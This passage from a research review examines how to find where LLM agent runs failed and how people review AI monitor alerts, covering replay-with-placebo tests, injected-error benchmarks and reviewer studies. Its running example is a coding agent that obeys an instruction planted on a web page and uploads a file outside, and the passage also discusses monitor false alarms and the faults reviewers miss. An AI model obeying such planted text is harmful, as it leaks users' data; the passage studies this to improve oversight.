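Every score above depends on where annotators decide a fault began. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit rule for its dataset of 31,264 agent runs. The onset is the earliest step where one can defensibly say that something is going wrong and where stepping in could plausibly have prevented what followed. The symptom is whatever makes the problem visible, such as an error message. If a tool fails because the agent relied on an unsupported assumption several steps earlier, the onset is the step where the agent committed to that assumption.

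In the run with the planted instruction, the onset and the decisive step are both step 5. But the rule also covers successful runs. Nine percent of the runs that passed the automatic check of their result still contained a fault, such as writing to a file before working out what the user meant.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the rule at this scale, and people checked a sample. The model and the people both considered 103 runs faulty, and in 97 of them they placed the onset within one step of each other. They agreed much more closely than LongRCA Bench's annotators did on long runs, but this result excludes runs where the model and the people disagreed about whether there was a fault.

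The rule also allows annotators to leave the onset blank when the evidence doesn't support a particular step. Who&When has no such option. Every failed run in it has exactly one labelled step, even when the experts were unsure.

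## Does correcting the named step change the outcome?

A method can agree with annotators' labels without finding a step that mattered. In October 2026, Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always names the last step of a failed run, whatever the run contains. It matched the label in 67, 88 and 96 percent of failures on three sets of customer-service runs.

It did so well because of how the labels were made. In most of these runs the agent did nothing harmful but gave up, often by handing the customer over to a human. No single step had ruined the task, so the labelling rule marked the point where the agent gave up, usually the end of the run.

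Naagarajan and Streif measured how many failed runs on τ-bench had a decisive step. The benchmark judges success by the final contents of a database, so they cut each failed run short at every possible point, applied the correct actions from there, and checked whether the database came out right. If it did, the task was still salvageable at that point. A step counted as decisive if the task was salvageable before it but not after it. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1 percent) had such a step. The share was 36 percent on airline tasks and 2 percent on retail tasks.

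This test is strict because it checks whether a perfect agent could still have finished the task, not whether this agent would have. In the other 530 failures, nothing the agent did made the task impossible to finish, but correcting an early misreading might have changed what it did next. The share also varies a lot between settings, with 87 percent for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks and 8 percent for a coding agent. The coding agent's share rises to 52 percent if a task counts as salvageable whenever the reference fix can still be applied, even if the tests then fail.

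On failures with a verified turning point, rules based on position lose their advantage. The best one was right 44 percent of the time, and a random guess would be right 43 percent of the time. (There were only 38 such failures in this comparison, and the runs were short.)

### Pointers against positional baselines

Naagarajan and Streif's distance detector scores a run by its most abnormal step, and that step can also serve as a pointer. The detector was fairly good at telling failed runs from successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.787 on their main set, but the pointer did badly:

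| Failed runs | Most abnormal step | Always the last step | Random step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Llama 70B | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Airline, Llama 8B | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Retail, Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

On the retail runs, a reviewer would have found the labelled step more often by picking a step at random than by using the detector. This is partly because the labels mostly reflect a convention. Still, a detector can recognize that a run failed without helping to find where it failed.

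Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the best positional baseline's step accuracy from the method's and reporting the difference. A positional baseline is a rule that picks the first, the middle or the last step in every run. These baselines are much weaker on Who&When, the benchmark of failed multi-agent runs. Always naming the first step is right in 16 percent of the short runs, and always naming the last is right in 12 percent of the long ones.

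Six of the ten published Who&When results they checked were clearly better than that. On the short runs, RAFFLES reached 52 percent, CORRECT 38 percent, and AgenTracer 37 percent, or 43 percent when given the task's correct answer. On the long runs, CHIEF reached 29 percent and RAFFLES 28 percent. The best results from the original Who&When paper were not clearly better than this baseline, and on the long runs they were worse. Always naming the second step is a harder baseline, at 26 percent on the short runs, but the four short-run results above still beat it.

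### Replay and the placebo

A method that beats a positional baseline is using the content of the run, but the step it names may still not have caused the failure. An investigator can test this by replaying the run with that step changed and letting the same agent continue from there. Because the agent may act differently each time, the investigator has to repeat the replay several times and count the successes. *DoVer* (2025) took this approach, treating an attribution as a hypothesis to test by intervention.

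The count needs a control, because an agent may succeed on a second try without any correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a placebo, in which they restore the run in the same way but replay the agent's original action. For a step *t* with original action *a* and replacement *a′*, the effect is

effect = (share of *k* continuations that succeed after *a′*) − (share of *k* continuations that succeed after *a*)

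Here is how this could work for the 12-step run in which a coding agent reads a planted instruction at step 3, adopts a bad plan at step 5 and uploads a file at step 9. A continuation succeeds if the agent fixes the test and sends nothing outside. The numbers are invented:

| Step changed | Replacement | Successes with replacement | Successes with placebo | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Read a different file first | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 |
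| 5 | Plan only to fix the test | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | +60 points |
| 9 | Run the tests, don't upload | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | +50 points |

Step 2 had nothing to do with the failure. But a debugging tool that named step 2 and allowed three attempts would appear to repair the run 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.6³), because each attempt has a 40 percent chance of avoiding the trap by luck. The placebo keeps the tool from getting credit for these lucky runs.

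With only ten continuations, the 95 percent interval for the effect at step 5 is wide, from about 26 to 94 points. This is enough to conclude that the plan mattered, but not that correcting it works better than stopping the upload.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often failures change by themselves. They collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks and reran the same tasks from the start. Only 68 percent of the reruns reproduced the original failure, even with the model's temperature, which controls its randomness, set to zero. When they replayed recorded results up to a chosen point and ran the system live only from there, the figure rose to 81 percent.

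Methods that rerun the whole task, including some that first criticize the failed answer, repaired at most 6.9 percent of the failures in three attempts. One targeted correction at a suspicious step repaired 20.2 percent. The low rate for reruns suggests that luck explains little of the difference, although an agent restarted mid-run may recover by luck more or less often than one starting over.

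### Letting the agent decide again

An investigator who doesn't know what the right action would have been can let the agent choose again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that keeps all steps before step *k* as recorded, resamples step *k* from the same model, and runs the agent forward many times. If the failure becomes much less common, the outcome was sensitive to that decision.

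Resampling step 2 also resamples steps 3 to 12. In the 12-step run, this would make step 2 seem to matter, but only because the agent gets another chance to reject the bad plan at step 5. Shah therefore names the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically clear effect, which is the last point where a new decision could rescue the run.

This step differs from the decisive one, which is the earliest whose correction would have prevented the failure. If the agent sometimes decides against the upload at step 9, the rule selects step 9, not step 5. The selected step can also shift later as the investigator adds continuations, since smaller effects can be detected in a larger sample. Redrawing can't expose a mistake that the agent makes every time. An agent that always obeys planted instructions would adopt the same plan again, so redrawing step 5 would have no effect, although replacing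 the plan would have prevented the upload.

Redrawing one step at a time also gives too much credit when steps interact. In Shah's test case, a failure occurs only if two steps both go wrong, and his formula implies that each goes wrong 30 percent of the time when redrawn. Failure is certain with both steps as recorded and has a probability of 0.09 with both redrawn, so there is a drop of 0.91 to explain. Redrawing from the first step onwards lowers the probability by 0.91, and redrawing only the second lowers it by 0.70, so the two credits add up to 1.61.

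Shah uses Shapley values to divide the credit for the failure between the two steps. Holding either step as recorded raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 0.30, and holding the other as well raises it to 1. Each step therefore adds 0.21 when held first and 0.70 when held second, an average of 0.455, and the two averages add up to the full rise of 0.91. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. But Shah validated the tool only on small artificial models like this one, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

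### Labels from injected errors

Researchers can create a failure with a known cause instead of looking for the cause of an existing one. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replayed the opening of a successful run exactly, injected an error at one step and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it kept only the injections that turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a labelled step, from 15 agent frameworks.

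These labels have a much better causal basis than an annotator's opinion, but the wording of an injected error can give it away. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting classifier that looks at each step in isolation, so it can't check a step against the rest of the run. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one text-game agent and in 95 percent of the runs of another system. GPT-4.1, given the complete text-game runs, found the faulty step in 59 percent of them.

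In the text-game runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the injected error, an unintended result of how the runs were resumed. Models fine-tuned on these labels reached nearly 100 percent accuracy. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points for the fine-tuned models and by at most 9 for models that were only prompted. High scores on *Who&When Pro* are therefore more doubtful for trained methods than for prompted ones.

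Success with injected errors may not carry over to natural failures either. On another benchmark, a word-counting classifier found 66 percent of the injected errors but only 20 percent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48 and 55 percent. (The natural failures mostly came from a different kind of task, which accounts for some of the gap.)

### Measuring the chance of success at every step

Replay can also check labels assigned by reading the record of a run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from many points in its own failed runs and estimated its chance of success from each. For example, if the agent succeeded 60 percent of the time from the start, 55 percent from step 20 and 5 percent from step 21, then step 21 would be where this agent lost most of its chance of success.

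Four OpenAI models read 47 failed runs and named the first mistake in each. Researchers directly tested 95 different steps that the models named, and 64 showed no drop in the chance of success. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also found a "mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs.

These results are strong evidence against relying on such labels, but the measurements are noisy. With 16 continuations on each side of a labelled step, a real drop of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. The researchers confirmed both ends of the largest drop with 32 or more continuations in only 13 of the 47 runs. Many runs also had no single turning point, because the agent's chance of success fell gradually over several steps.

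The measured curve was more useful for deciding when to abandon a run and start again. By the paper's estimates, restarting at the point the curve indicated would raise the success rate from 44 to 57 percent, while restarting at a model's labelled step would lower it by 3 to 8 points. But each curve took an average of 331 continuations, which is far too many for routine use.

### ReplayRCA

Canale and Soulis use replay to score the models that diagnose failures. Their test environment, OpsWorld, simulates the back office of an online retailer, where an agent handles refunds, product recalls and stock records. They used small models as the agent and kept 62 failures that the same model tended to repeat. These runs averaged 66 steps.

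A diagnosing model sees the whole run, is told that the run failed, and has to pick one step and one replacement action. The software discards or shortens free text in that action so the model can't use it to pass instructions to the agent. The original agent then continues the run five times after the replacement and five times after the placebo.

| Model | Effect in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
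| Grok 4.7 | +51.3 | 40 to 63 |
| Kimi K3 | +48.4 | 38 to 59 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +48.4 | 37 to 60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | 35 to 59 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | 35 to 55 |
| GLM 5.3 | +45.2 | 36 to 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +42.9 | 33 to 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +42.9 | 32 to 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +42.3 | 31 to 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +38.4 | 28 to 48 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | 26 to 47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +36.1 | 26 to 47 |
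| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | 22 to 43 |

The order of the models in the table means little, because none of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. Claude Haiku 5.5, which is last in the table, scored +47.4 at the highest setting. The table does show that one well-chosen action can often rescue a failed run. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model found a repair, perhaps because those runs contained several independent mistakes.

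The placebo was essential because agents succeeded 27.7 percent of the time when the researchers restarted runs at random steps without correcting anything. This happened even though the researchers had selected failures that rarely resolved themselves when restarted at one early point, where the average success rate was 3.5 percent.

One late-delivery case shows how much the exact step matters. The agent had issued the refunds correctly, but its email to the customer left something out. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and after each rewrite the agent succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with one out of five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount at step 42, and the agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes out of five for the placebo, an effect of −60 percentage points. A scoring rule that accepts answers within one step of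 the label would have counted Gemini's choice of step 42 as correct.

Canale and Soulis also forced GPT-6.1 Sol to act at the last step but let it choose the action. Its effect fell 17.1 points, from +45.2 to +28.1. They fairly present this as evidence that the last-step shortcut fails under replay. However, they describe Naagarajan and Streif's result of 67 to 96 percent as applying to existing benchmarks in general, when it holds only for the sets where agents mostly gave up.

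Agreement with other models was a poor substitute for replay. In 87 percent of cases, GPT-6 Astra picked the step that most other models chose. This was the highest rate of any model, but it ranked eighth for repairs. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and repairs was 0.43.

### Explaining a failure and preventing one

In a second test, a supervising model watches the run live. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it can let the agent proceed or replace the action, but may intervene only once. The supervisor doesn't know whether the run will fail. Canale and Soulis mixed the 62 failing runs with 25 successful ones and deducted 5 points for each intervention.

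| Supervisor | Effect on failing runs, live | Effect of same model after the failure | Interventions in 25 good runs | Net score, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | +47.1 | 2 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | not tested | 3 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | +32.3 | 1 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | +37.1 | 8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | +45.2 | 3 | +18.1 |

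GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing failures afterwards but the weakest at preventing them. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower on prevention than on repair, a statistically significant difference. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear gap, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

Sol seems to have intervened too early. In 81 percent of its interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a policy document, instead of correcting the pending action. The other supervisors did this in 41 to 48 percent of theirs. After reading, the agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

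DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small model that anyone can download, and Canale and Soulis take its result as a sign that small models could supervise deployed agents. However, the same model had produced 41 of the 62 failures, so it was mostly supervising itself, and that may have helped it predict which correction would work.

Failures were also much more common than they would usually be in practice. If 2 percent of runs were heading for failure and Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened at the same rates as it did here, about four in five of its interventions would fall on runs that were going well.

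### When the restored run isn't the same run

Replay requires restoring the system to its state before the changed step. An operator can't unsend an email or recover a file from an outside address, so the experiment needs a simulator or an isolated copy of the system. Recorded results can replace live responses up to the changed step, but the agent may then do something for which no recording exists. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope, and ReplayRCA runs entirely in simulation.

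Some runs can't be restored even in an isolated copy. Shen and colleagues could exactly reproduce only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, because the others printed values that changed each time. Conclusions from replay therefore apply only to the kinds of failures that can be replayed.

A restored run can also look right but differ from the original in hidden ways. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code of 71 failures in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the documented settings, 66 matched the original in their databases and test results, but only 42 matched on every check. Most of the mismatches were harmless, such as a different expiry time in a login token. Resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised the number that matched on every check to 68.

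But two reconstructions of the same run can pass every check and still behave differently afterward. In one case, logging out cut off access with an earlier login token in the first reconstruction, where repeated logins had produced identical tokens, but not in the second, where they had produced different ones.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a similar problem when they saved and restored 24 states of a test environment with tools that sometimes fail at random. The restored run diverged from the live one in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 states when they failed 20 percent of the time. Five copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, so comparing copies would have missed the error. The saved state lacked the position of the random-number generator,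 and saving that too removed every divergence.

The test used a fixed program in place of a language model, and the final grade never changed, so it is unclear how often such errors would alter a diagnosis. Comparing the correction with a placebo gives some protection because both start from the same flawed copy. The comparison is still valid, but it may describe a slightly different run from the one that raised the alert.

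### A repair for one agent may not suit another

A correction works only if the agent can continue from it. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) shows how much this matters when one model tests corrections for another. A 14-billion-parameter model replayed possible corrections to a 7-billion-parameter model's failures on simulated household tasks, then chose among them. Its choices raised the smaller model's success rate by 25 points less than choices based on the smaller model's own replays. Choosing well raised success by about 71 points over choosing at random, so relying on the larger model, which was from the same family, lost about a third of the benefit.

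In one run, going to the fridge could help both models. It helped the smaller model most at the first step. The larger model already succeeded from that step without help, so going to the fridge helped it most at step 20. More replays with the larger model hardly helped.

The loss was greatest when a retrained version of the agent chose repairs for the version it came from. After one round of training on verified repairs, the new version's choices lost 55 to 60 points. It could succeed after almost any of the candidate actions, so its success didn't indicate which ones the old version needed. A diagnosis may therefore stop being valid when an operator updates the agent. The loss from using a substitute was only 3 points on τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark, but the choice of repair mattered little there.

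### A good place to intervene, and the first cause

Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the document or correcting the refund could repair the run. Under a replay test, both steps would count as correct answers, even though the fault began at step 5. Either correction can stop the damage, but preventing similar failures requires knowing why the agent skipped the document.

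Testing several steps helps, because the earliest step with a clear effect is a better candidate for the origin than the step with the largest effect. The origin may still lie outside the agent's actions, as with the planted web page at step 3, and testing that requires changing what the agent read, not what it did. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* also argues that such failures often have several plausible attributions, and the TRAIL runs, with about four marked errors each, seem consistent with this.

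In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Whoever makes the claim should restore the agent to a saved state, change only the part of the history they blame, and let the agent continue. The change can be to remove an error, attribute the same text to a different source, substitute neutral text of equal length, or insert an error that wasn't there. The claimant should also report how closely a restored run with no edits matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that this was not reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

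Without an intervention, the makeup of a test set can make one component look especially dangerous. In one collection of attacks on agents, 84.9 percent of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6 percent of the labelled test tasks delivered the attack that way, so the figure mostly reflects how the collection was built.

The proposed standard is sound for causal claims, though Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't yet applied it to a real attribution. Following it for every alert would take a lot of computation. For a team with seven alerts a day, measuring full curves as Shen and colleagues did would take about 2,300 continuations daily, while testing one named step per alert with five replacements and five placebos would take 70. The standard also allows a method that needs less computation than individual replays, if someone has validated it against replays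 on a representative sample. An operator could then use a model's reading of the run for everyday alerts and keep replay for checking that method and for the most important failures.

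## Do pointers make human review faster or more accurate?

A pointer helps a reviewer only if checking it takes less time than finding the fault without it and the reviewer notices when it is wrong. The closest experiments had people check a web agent's answers, network alerts or an AI-written research paper. None of them isolates the effect of a pointer on people who review AI safety alerts, so the case for showing pointers rests on related evidence and some arithmetic.

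### What review costs without help

The experts who labelled the failed runs in Who&When needed about 27 minutes per run, or roughly 1.8 minutes for each of the 15 or so steps in an average run. At that rate, reviewing the roughly seven alerts a day at OpenAI would take about three hours.

Checking only whether an agent's final answer is right takes less time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) timed people who checked the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent system that browses the web for users. A check took 233 seconds on average with the standard display of the agent's steps. But checks had a soft limit of five minutes, and 27 percent of the verdicts were wrong, so a reliable check would probably take longer.

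Finer audits take far more work. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), two annotators each checked the same 20 runs of research agents, which contained about 8,800 separate claims, actions and parts of questions, or about 440 items per run. At 20 seconds an item, one annotator would need almost two and a half hours for each run.

Reviewers can miss nearly every error even in a long review. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four people had up to an hour each to look for errors in an AI-written paper, with access to its code. Together they found one of the 36 errors the researchers had planted.

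### When a pointer saves time

An invented example shows what the saving depends on. A run has 30 steps, and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to read each one, or 600 seconds for the whole run. With a pointer, the reviewer first reads the five steps around the named one, which takes 100 seconds, and stops if the fault is there. If it isn't, the reviewer starts again and reads the whole run. Suppose the pointer leads to the fault 36 percent of the time, which is how often Claude Opus 5 named the labelled step in long runs. The expected time is then

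100 + 0.64 × 600 = 484 seconds

This is a saving of 19 percent. The first check takes a sixth as long as a full reading, so the pointer saves time if it is right more than about 17 percent of the time (5/30). That is a low threshold, and a window of five steps should also catch some near misses that the 36 percent figure doesn't count.

However, this comparison overstates the pointer's benefit because it assumes that a reviewer without one always reads to the end. If reviewers instead stop when they find the fault, and the fault is equally likely to be at any step, they read an average of 15.5 steps in 310 seconds. The expected time with the pointer is then about 298 seconds, so the pointer saves only 12 seconds, and the break-even accuracy rises to 32 percent.

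The model also assumes that reviewers notice when the pointer is wrong. If they instead accept half of the wrong pointers, the expected time falls from 484 to 292 seconds because they skip the full reading more often, but 32 percent of reviews end with the wrong diagnosis. A trial that measured only time would show a large improvement despite these errors.

False alarms change the result even more. A false alarm contains no fault, so a careful reviewer reads the five steps, finds nothing and then reads the whole run, which takes 700 seconds. If a share *r* of alerts are real and the pointer is right in a share *p* of those, the expected time is

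100 + (1 − *rp*) × 600 seconds

The pointer now saves time only if *rp* is more than 1/6. With 12 false alerts for every true one, as for the hijacking detector, the average review takes 683 seconds, which is 83 seconds longer than without a pointer. Even a perfect pointer would make reviews slower. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) describes a set of 74,909 security alerts with a smaller share of false ones; analysts had judged about half benign. At that rate, a pointer that is right 36 percent of the time would save less than 10 seconds per alert.

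Reviewers could be much faster if the pointer let them dismiss false alarms early. If the five steps made it obvious that the user had asked for the upload, 100 seconds might be enough. The average for the 12-to-1 mix would then be about 130 seconds. But reviewers would have to tell false alarms apart from real alerts where the pointer missed the fault. A reviewer who closed every alert whose five steps looked harmless would also close 64 percent of the real ones.

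Faithfulness is the most important property of a pointer for clearing false alarms. If a removal test shows that the alert depended on one step, and that step is harmless, the reason for the alert is gone. The run could still contain something the monitor missed, but that is equally true of runs that raised no alert.

### Three studies of people checking a web agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Magentic-UI's standard display lists the agent's plan, describes each action and shows screenshots.

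In the first study, participants had the agent work on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem, which happened six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Many participants also complained that the record was wordy and repetitive.

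In the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots, and a list of the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants caught 39 percent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the text and 65 percent with the list. They also took longest with the list, at 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for the others, including time spent thinking aloud. Each kind of summary was used on different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the differences.

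Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants caught errors least often with the flowchart, which emphasized the process most. A display that shows a neat sequence of steps leading to an alert could have the same effect, because the sequence can look convincing even if one step is wrong.

For the final study, the researchers developed the list into a full interface and compared it with the standard display. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong. In the new interface, clicking a requirement or assumption took the participant to highlighted passages and screenshots. The interface therefore pointed to the evidence on each requirement rather than to a suspected mistake.

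| Measure | Standard display | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when the participant caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when the participant missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

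Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, when participants caught an error, they were on average 41 seconds faster with the new interface. Dividing that by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives 0.67, or 0.65 after the correction.

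The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with both the standard display and the new interface. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from the correct answers, two of which participants had rejected with the standard display. Participants who missed an error were more confident in their verdict with the new interface.

One likely reason is that the researchers based the annotations on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface put a green tick next to that requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. A display of safety alerts would have the same weakness if it presented the agent's explanation of a step as though someone had checked it.

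However, a study of twelve people can't establish much. Four of the five intervals in the table include zero, and the fifth barely excludes it. Catching 13 of 24 errors is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 72 percent, and the real uncertainty is probably greater because each person made several judgments. A study would need nearly 90 reviews of wrong answers with each display to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54 to 74 percent. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

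### Studies of security alerts

People who review network alerts face a similar problem, with too many alerts and too much data on each. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selects which groups of variables an analyst should look at. The researchers had no records of real analysts at work, so they trained the assistant to imitate simulated ones.

Thirteen people took part, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each classified four alerts with all the variables shown and four with only the assistant's selection. Both displays included SHAP charts showing how each variable contributed to the classification. With the selection, accuracy rose from 65.4 to 86.5 percent, and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds.

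Recognizing false alarms accounted for 7 of the 11 additional correct answers. Each set of four alerts contained one false alarm. Nobody recognized it with all the variables on display, but 7 of the 13 did with the selection. This is encouraging for AI monitors, but it rests on very few distinct alerts.

In a third condition, participants could switch between the selection and the full set. Accuracy fell back to 65.4 percent, the time rose to 183 seconds, and again nobody recognized the false alarm. Participants said the two views felt like two versions of the assistant that sometimes disagreed. This condition always came last, so tiredness may explain some of the decline. But the selection may also have helped earlier by hiding the rest of the data, and hiding data would be risky in a safety review where the pointer may be wrong.

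Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation about an alert. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each handled 16 simulated alerts, four with each style:

| Style | Correct | Seconds per alert | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bar showing the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
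| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| A statement of what would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| A confidence bar with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The last two styles did not differ significantly in accuracy, but both did better than the first two. Participants read the written reasons quickly, and the novices tended to trust them too much.

Every condition included an explanation, so the study can't show whether any of the styles is better than no explanation. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI's recommendation was right. If it usually was, some of the higher accuracy could come from people following it more readily. The "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust, so a higher score shows that people trusted the system more, but not that they trusted it at the right times.

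Some work on explaining alerts includes no independent reviewers. In *PROVEX*, Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025) explain the alerts of a system that looks for unusual chains of events on a computer, such as a web server opening a command shell. They tested their method by removing events it had named. Removing the shell event lowered the anomaly score by 78 percent and stopped the alert, while removing either of two low-ranked events lowered the score by at most 3 percent. This is good evidence that the pointer was faithful, but they judged its usefulness only through their own case study of one known attack and informal feedback from peers.

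The method also explained false alarms as readily as real ones. When the detector flagged harmless maintenance, the explanation correctly identified the unusual events behind the score. An analyst might use this to recognize the detector's mistake, or might take it as confirmation that something was wrong. A case study by the method's own developers can't show which happens more often.

### People working with an audit agent

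The largest reported benefit comes from the experiment by Queen and colleagues. DiscoveryAgent is an AI system that does research over many rounds and saves a record of each query, result and change to its code. An audit agent, a language model with access to that record, answers questions about it and can look for errors.

The researchers randomly split eight people into two groups of four and gave everyone the same paper and code. One group also had the audit agent and the saved record, while the other wasn't allowed to use any AI tools. The people with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 of the 36 planted errors, compared with 0.25 for the others. They submitted 33 findings in total, 14 of which matched a planted error, while the other group submitted 21, of which one matched.

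The experiment doesn't show what caused the fourteenfold difference, because the first group had an AI assistant, a fuller record and a different interface, any of which could have helped. Its members might have done just as well by giving the paper and code to an ordinary coding agent. They still missed about 90 percent of the planted errors.

In one session, a participant caught a bad pointer. The audit agent had flagged a statistical inconsistency, and the participant challenged it with evidence from a figure in the paper. The agent then withdrew its claim because the two numbers measured different things. The participant could correct the agent because the evidence was available and the agent could answer questions. With a fixed label on a step, a reviewer would have to work out the mistake alone.

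Another experiment by Queen and colleagues tested AI reviewers, which layered monitoring systems also use. They took 50 claims from a research agent's final report, altered 25 and had AI auditors look for the altered ones. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an F1 score of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's record and 0.268 with only the report. Evidence that is hard to find can also mislead AI reviewers. On the record of a different system, Kosmos, half of the auditors missed one inflated figure because the relevant summary only referred to another file that contained the true value.

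### Measuring how much a reviewer has to see

Trials with people are expensive, so researchers often need another way to compare explanations. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) proposes counting how many variables an analyst has to see before recognizing an anomaly. Each explanation is an ordered list of variables. The analyst sees the first variable, then the first two, and so on until confident that the case is a real anomaly. An explanation is better if the analyst needs fewer variables.

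The same idea could work for steps. In the 12-step run with the planted instruction, a reviewer who saw the upload at step 9 might still wonder whether the user had asked for it, and the web page at step 3 would probably answer that. An explanation that listed steps 9 and 3 first would score 2, while one that put the harmless file name at step 7 before them would score 3.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared two ways of ordering the variables. The marginal method, which resembles the keep-only test, starts with the variable that looks most abnormal alone, then adds whichever variable makes the combination look most abnormal. The dropout method, which resembles the removal test, starts with the variable whose removal makes the case look most normal.

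The marginal and dropout methods were compared on more than 10,000 datasets made from seven original ones. The marginal method was significantly better on four of the seven and never significantly worse. On network intrusions described by 41 variables, it needed only about one variable on average. The paper suggests that the dropout method gives a weak signal at the start, perhaps for the same reason that removing one passage at a time works poorly when passages are duplicated.

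However, the analysts in these tests were classifiers trained on labelled data. Each one recognized an anomaly once its estimated probability that the case was normal fell below a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3. A classifier doesn't get tired or become overconfident because a display looks thorough, so the tests provide little evidence about over-reliance.

The measure also counts only real anomalies. An explanation that shows the most suspicious parts first will score well, even if the same approach makes harmless cases look suspicious. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not help analysts clear normal cases faster. For an AI monitor whose alerts are mostly false alarms, an evaluation would also need to count how much a reviewer has to see before correctly closing one.

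### What to show a reviewer

A sensible display would include several candidate components with the evidence for each, the result of a removal test, and an easy way to open the full run. Researchers have tested some of these features with people, but not all of them together.

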